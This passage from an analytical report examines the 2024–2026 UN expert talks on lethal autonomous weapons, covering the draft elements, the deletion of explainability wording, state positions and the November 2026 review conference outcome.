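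From 2024 to 2026 the group's task was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". These provisions might later become a treaty or a political declaration, or might not lead to any instrument. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft in 2024 and kept revising it, which is why diplomats call it the rolling text. He told a later meeting that the group had spent 30 days in formal session on the task, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which the UN does not treat as an official record.

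The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists versions of the rolling text dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, draft reports dated 7 July and 3 September, and a final report. The group agreed on the elements, which are not binding, during the night of 4 September (Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026).

The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if an operator has set the parameters of its targets.

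On the last day, the chair recorded the group's understanding that a revised definition applies to a system based on its capabilities, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that officers have identified, from a category within which the weapon itself determines what to attack. According to the United Nations transcript, the definition covers a weapon that chooses within a category. The Pentagon draws much the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. The radar order and the convoy order both leave the weapon to choose within a category, so the definition covers both and gives no basis for treating them differently.

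### What the December draft required

The December draft contains prohibitions and a longer list of measures that states "should" take. The table applies some of them to the munition that would attack hostile vehicles near a town. Later drafts changed several provisions.

| Subject | The December 2025 draft | Effect on the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Forbids use if the effects of an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Probably forbids it among civilian traffic |
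| Target types | States should limit the types of target and restrict use to "military objects" | Excludes civilian trucks, but doesn't say how the software must recognise them |
| Time and area | States should limit the duration, the area and the number of attacks | Reduces the harm from a wrong choice |
| Learning | The weapon should not significantly change its mission parameters without a person | Could stop it from revising its criterion in flight |
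| Testing | States should run tests, including realistic simulations, so that people understand the weapon's abilities and limits | Sets no error rate and names no answer key |
| Legal judgement | States should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations | Depends on when the human must do so |

The draft's provision on legal judgement comes closest to addressing evaluative goals. Read strictly, it could rule out software that decides which vehicles are hostile, because no human has made the legal assessment. A more permissive reading could allow such software if the commander assessed the whole mission before launch and judged its likely effects lawful. The draft's reference to the "effects" of the identification, selection and engagement functions slightly favours the permissive reading, because a commander can estimate effects without knowing the criterion the software applies.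 Sari and the ICRC disagree about how much of the assessment people can finish before the weapon finds a target, and the draft does not resolve this.

The restriction to military objects would help most with weapons that target people, because a person is not an object. Taken literally, it would keep autonomous weapons from having to judge whether someone is surrendering or directly participating in hostilities, unless that person is inside a vehicle or building. But the draft says only that states should apply this restriction. It forbids using these weapons to attack civilians, which existing law already forbids, but it has no general ban on targeting people. It also doesn't limit targets to objects that are military *by nature*, as the ICRC wants, so a government could argue that a civilian pickup carrying fighters had become a military object. The weapon might then have to judge whether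 fighters were using each pickup.

The draft therefore covers evaluative goals indirectly, through its provisions on what users can anticipate and what a human must assess. It would allow the order to attack "hostile vehicles" on a closed road where only enemy vehicles could appear.

### The deletion of "predictable" and "explainable"

An earlier, more demanding draft called for states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. That wording was gone by January 2026, and the December draft referred instead to effects that users could adequately anticipate and control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked the group to restore the earlier wording.

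Some of these words apparently returned in a later version, because Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate also complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had brought changes at the last minute.

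Requiring a weapon's effects to be "anticipated" is different from requiring them to be "explainable". Suppose an army has tested the drone that attacks hostile people in the valley, and expects about one attack in a hundred to be wrongful. It could claim to have anticipated the effects, at least as an overall error rate, without knowing that the drone attacks armed herders. If the effects had to be explainable, the army would not meet the requirement, because it could not say why the drone attacked the herders.

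There is also a case against the stricter wording. On 3 September the chair said that some delegations did not regard certain terms in the draft as agreed terms in the law of armed conflict, or as having a shared meaning. The transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), does not list the terms, but these four are likely to be among them. "Explainable" could mean that engineers can trace every calculation, or only that a commander knows what usually triggers an attack. Under the first meaning, states might have to give up some of the systems that are better at telling tanks from other objects.

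The draft of 3 September also weakened the requirement on understanding. States would have to ensure that the weapon could be understood, rather than that people did understand it, because, as the chair explained, understanding is difficult to ensure. He later told the states that the agreed measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This might still rule out a weapon whose choice of targets nobody understands. But a government could argue that its engineers would be able to understand the weapon given enough time, and launch it before they did.

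Two other deletions concern weapons before they reach the battlefield. The December draft asked states to refrain from making, buying or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed a paragraph that Austria described as covering manufacturing and other issues. He explained that some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken duties states already have. Human Rights Watch says the final text does not mention design and development.

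These deletions matter more for a weapon that judges hostility than for a Harpy. Analysts shape that weapon's criterion during development by labelling the training videos, and when an officer launches it, there may be nobody nearby who can explain how they labelled them. The text still calls for legal reviews, which can begin during development, but reviewers may not get to see the data. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data sets. Its statement is not part of the agreed elements, though it indicates what Türkiye would resist in a treaty. An outside inspector would need access to the training data to find out which videos were labelled "hostile".

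### Who wants new rules

By September 2026, 76 states supported opening negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch counts 70 of them among the convention's 128 members, a small majority. Many want a two-tier instrument, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, as the ICRC recommends. Austria argues that humans must always stay in control and that states need legal clarity, because differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

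None of these positions requires a ban on evaluative goals as such, but the UN human rights office comes closer to one. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), it has questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments that international law requires. That concern applies much more to judging hostility or excessive harm than to matching a radar signal.

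Russia considers existing law sufficient. Its delegate said in September that the law of armed conflict applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Under this position, each government would decide for itself whether a machine may judge who is hostile.

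The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and sought flexibility in the September text on how people exercise judgement. Türkiye said that references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and should not require constant human control. It opposes using the group's work as the basis for a treaty.

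These positions also have a less principled motive. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, notes that countries which already have the technology are reluctant to accept limits on it. But a state with advanced weapons can also sincerely believe that existing law covers them. This belief has some merit, since using a weapon that kills herders indiscriminately is already unlawful. However, existing law lacks an agreed procedure for finding out before launch whether a weapon will do so.

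China's position is less clear. It welcomed the September report and said it supports the continuous development of rules within the convention, but asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate for the next stage, which could mean a treaty or another round of discussion. Britain similarly stressed military and technical expertise and a way forward that could command broad support. Other governments were willing to accept less than they wanted. Switzerland called the draft of 3 September the minimum basis for moving forward, and France reminded delegates that the draft was not a treaty.

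### The October vote and the November conference

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News reports that 163 states voted in favour and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. All 193 UN members sit on the committee, so the other 25 abstained or did not vote. China was not among the five opponents, but it may not have voted in favour.

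The resolution is not binding. Far more states supported it than the 76 that had backed negotiations in September. This is not very surprising, because the General Assembly has more members than the convention and a vote for a general call to negotiate commits a government to little.

In November the convention's members met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference, which could have opened treaty negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed this, but the effort failed, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russia's procedural objections also led to several formal meetings being cancelled.

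The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to start negotiating one immediately.

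Consensus helps to explain why the wording has become weaker. In *Lowest Common Denominator*, a study of the bargaining over these weapons, Geith (2026) found that several great powers consistently oppose new regulation, while most other parties want stricter rules. Weaker states respond by forming coalitions. Geith found that great-power opposition and these coalitions together hinder the mutual concessions that a consensus rule might be expected to encourage. Even if a majority keeps the word "explainable" in a draft for months, it can still be removed on the last night.

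The conference did not add a rule on evaluative goals. The expert group could still write one by 2028, for example by requiring states to specify each type of target in terms that a tester can check. Any member, including Russia, could block such a rule.

States that want more could negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. No single government could then veto the text, but any government could decline to join, as the United States, Russia and Israel have done with both of those treaties.
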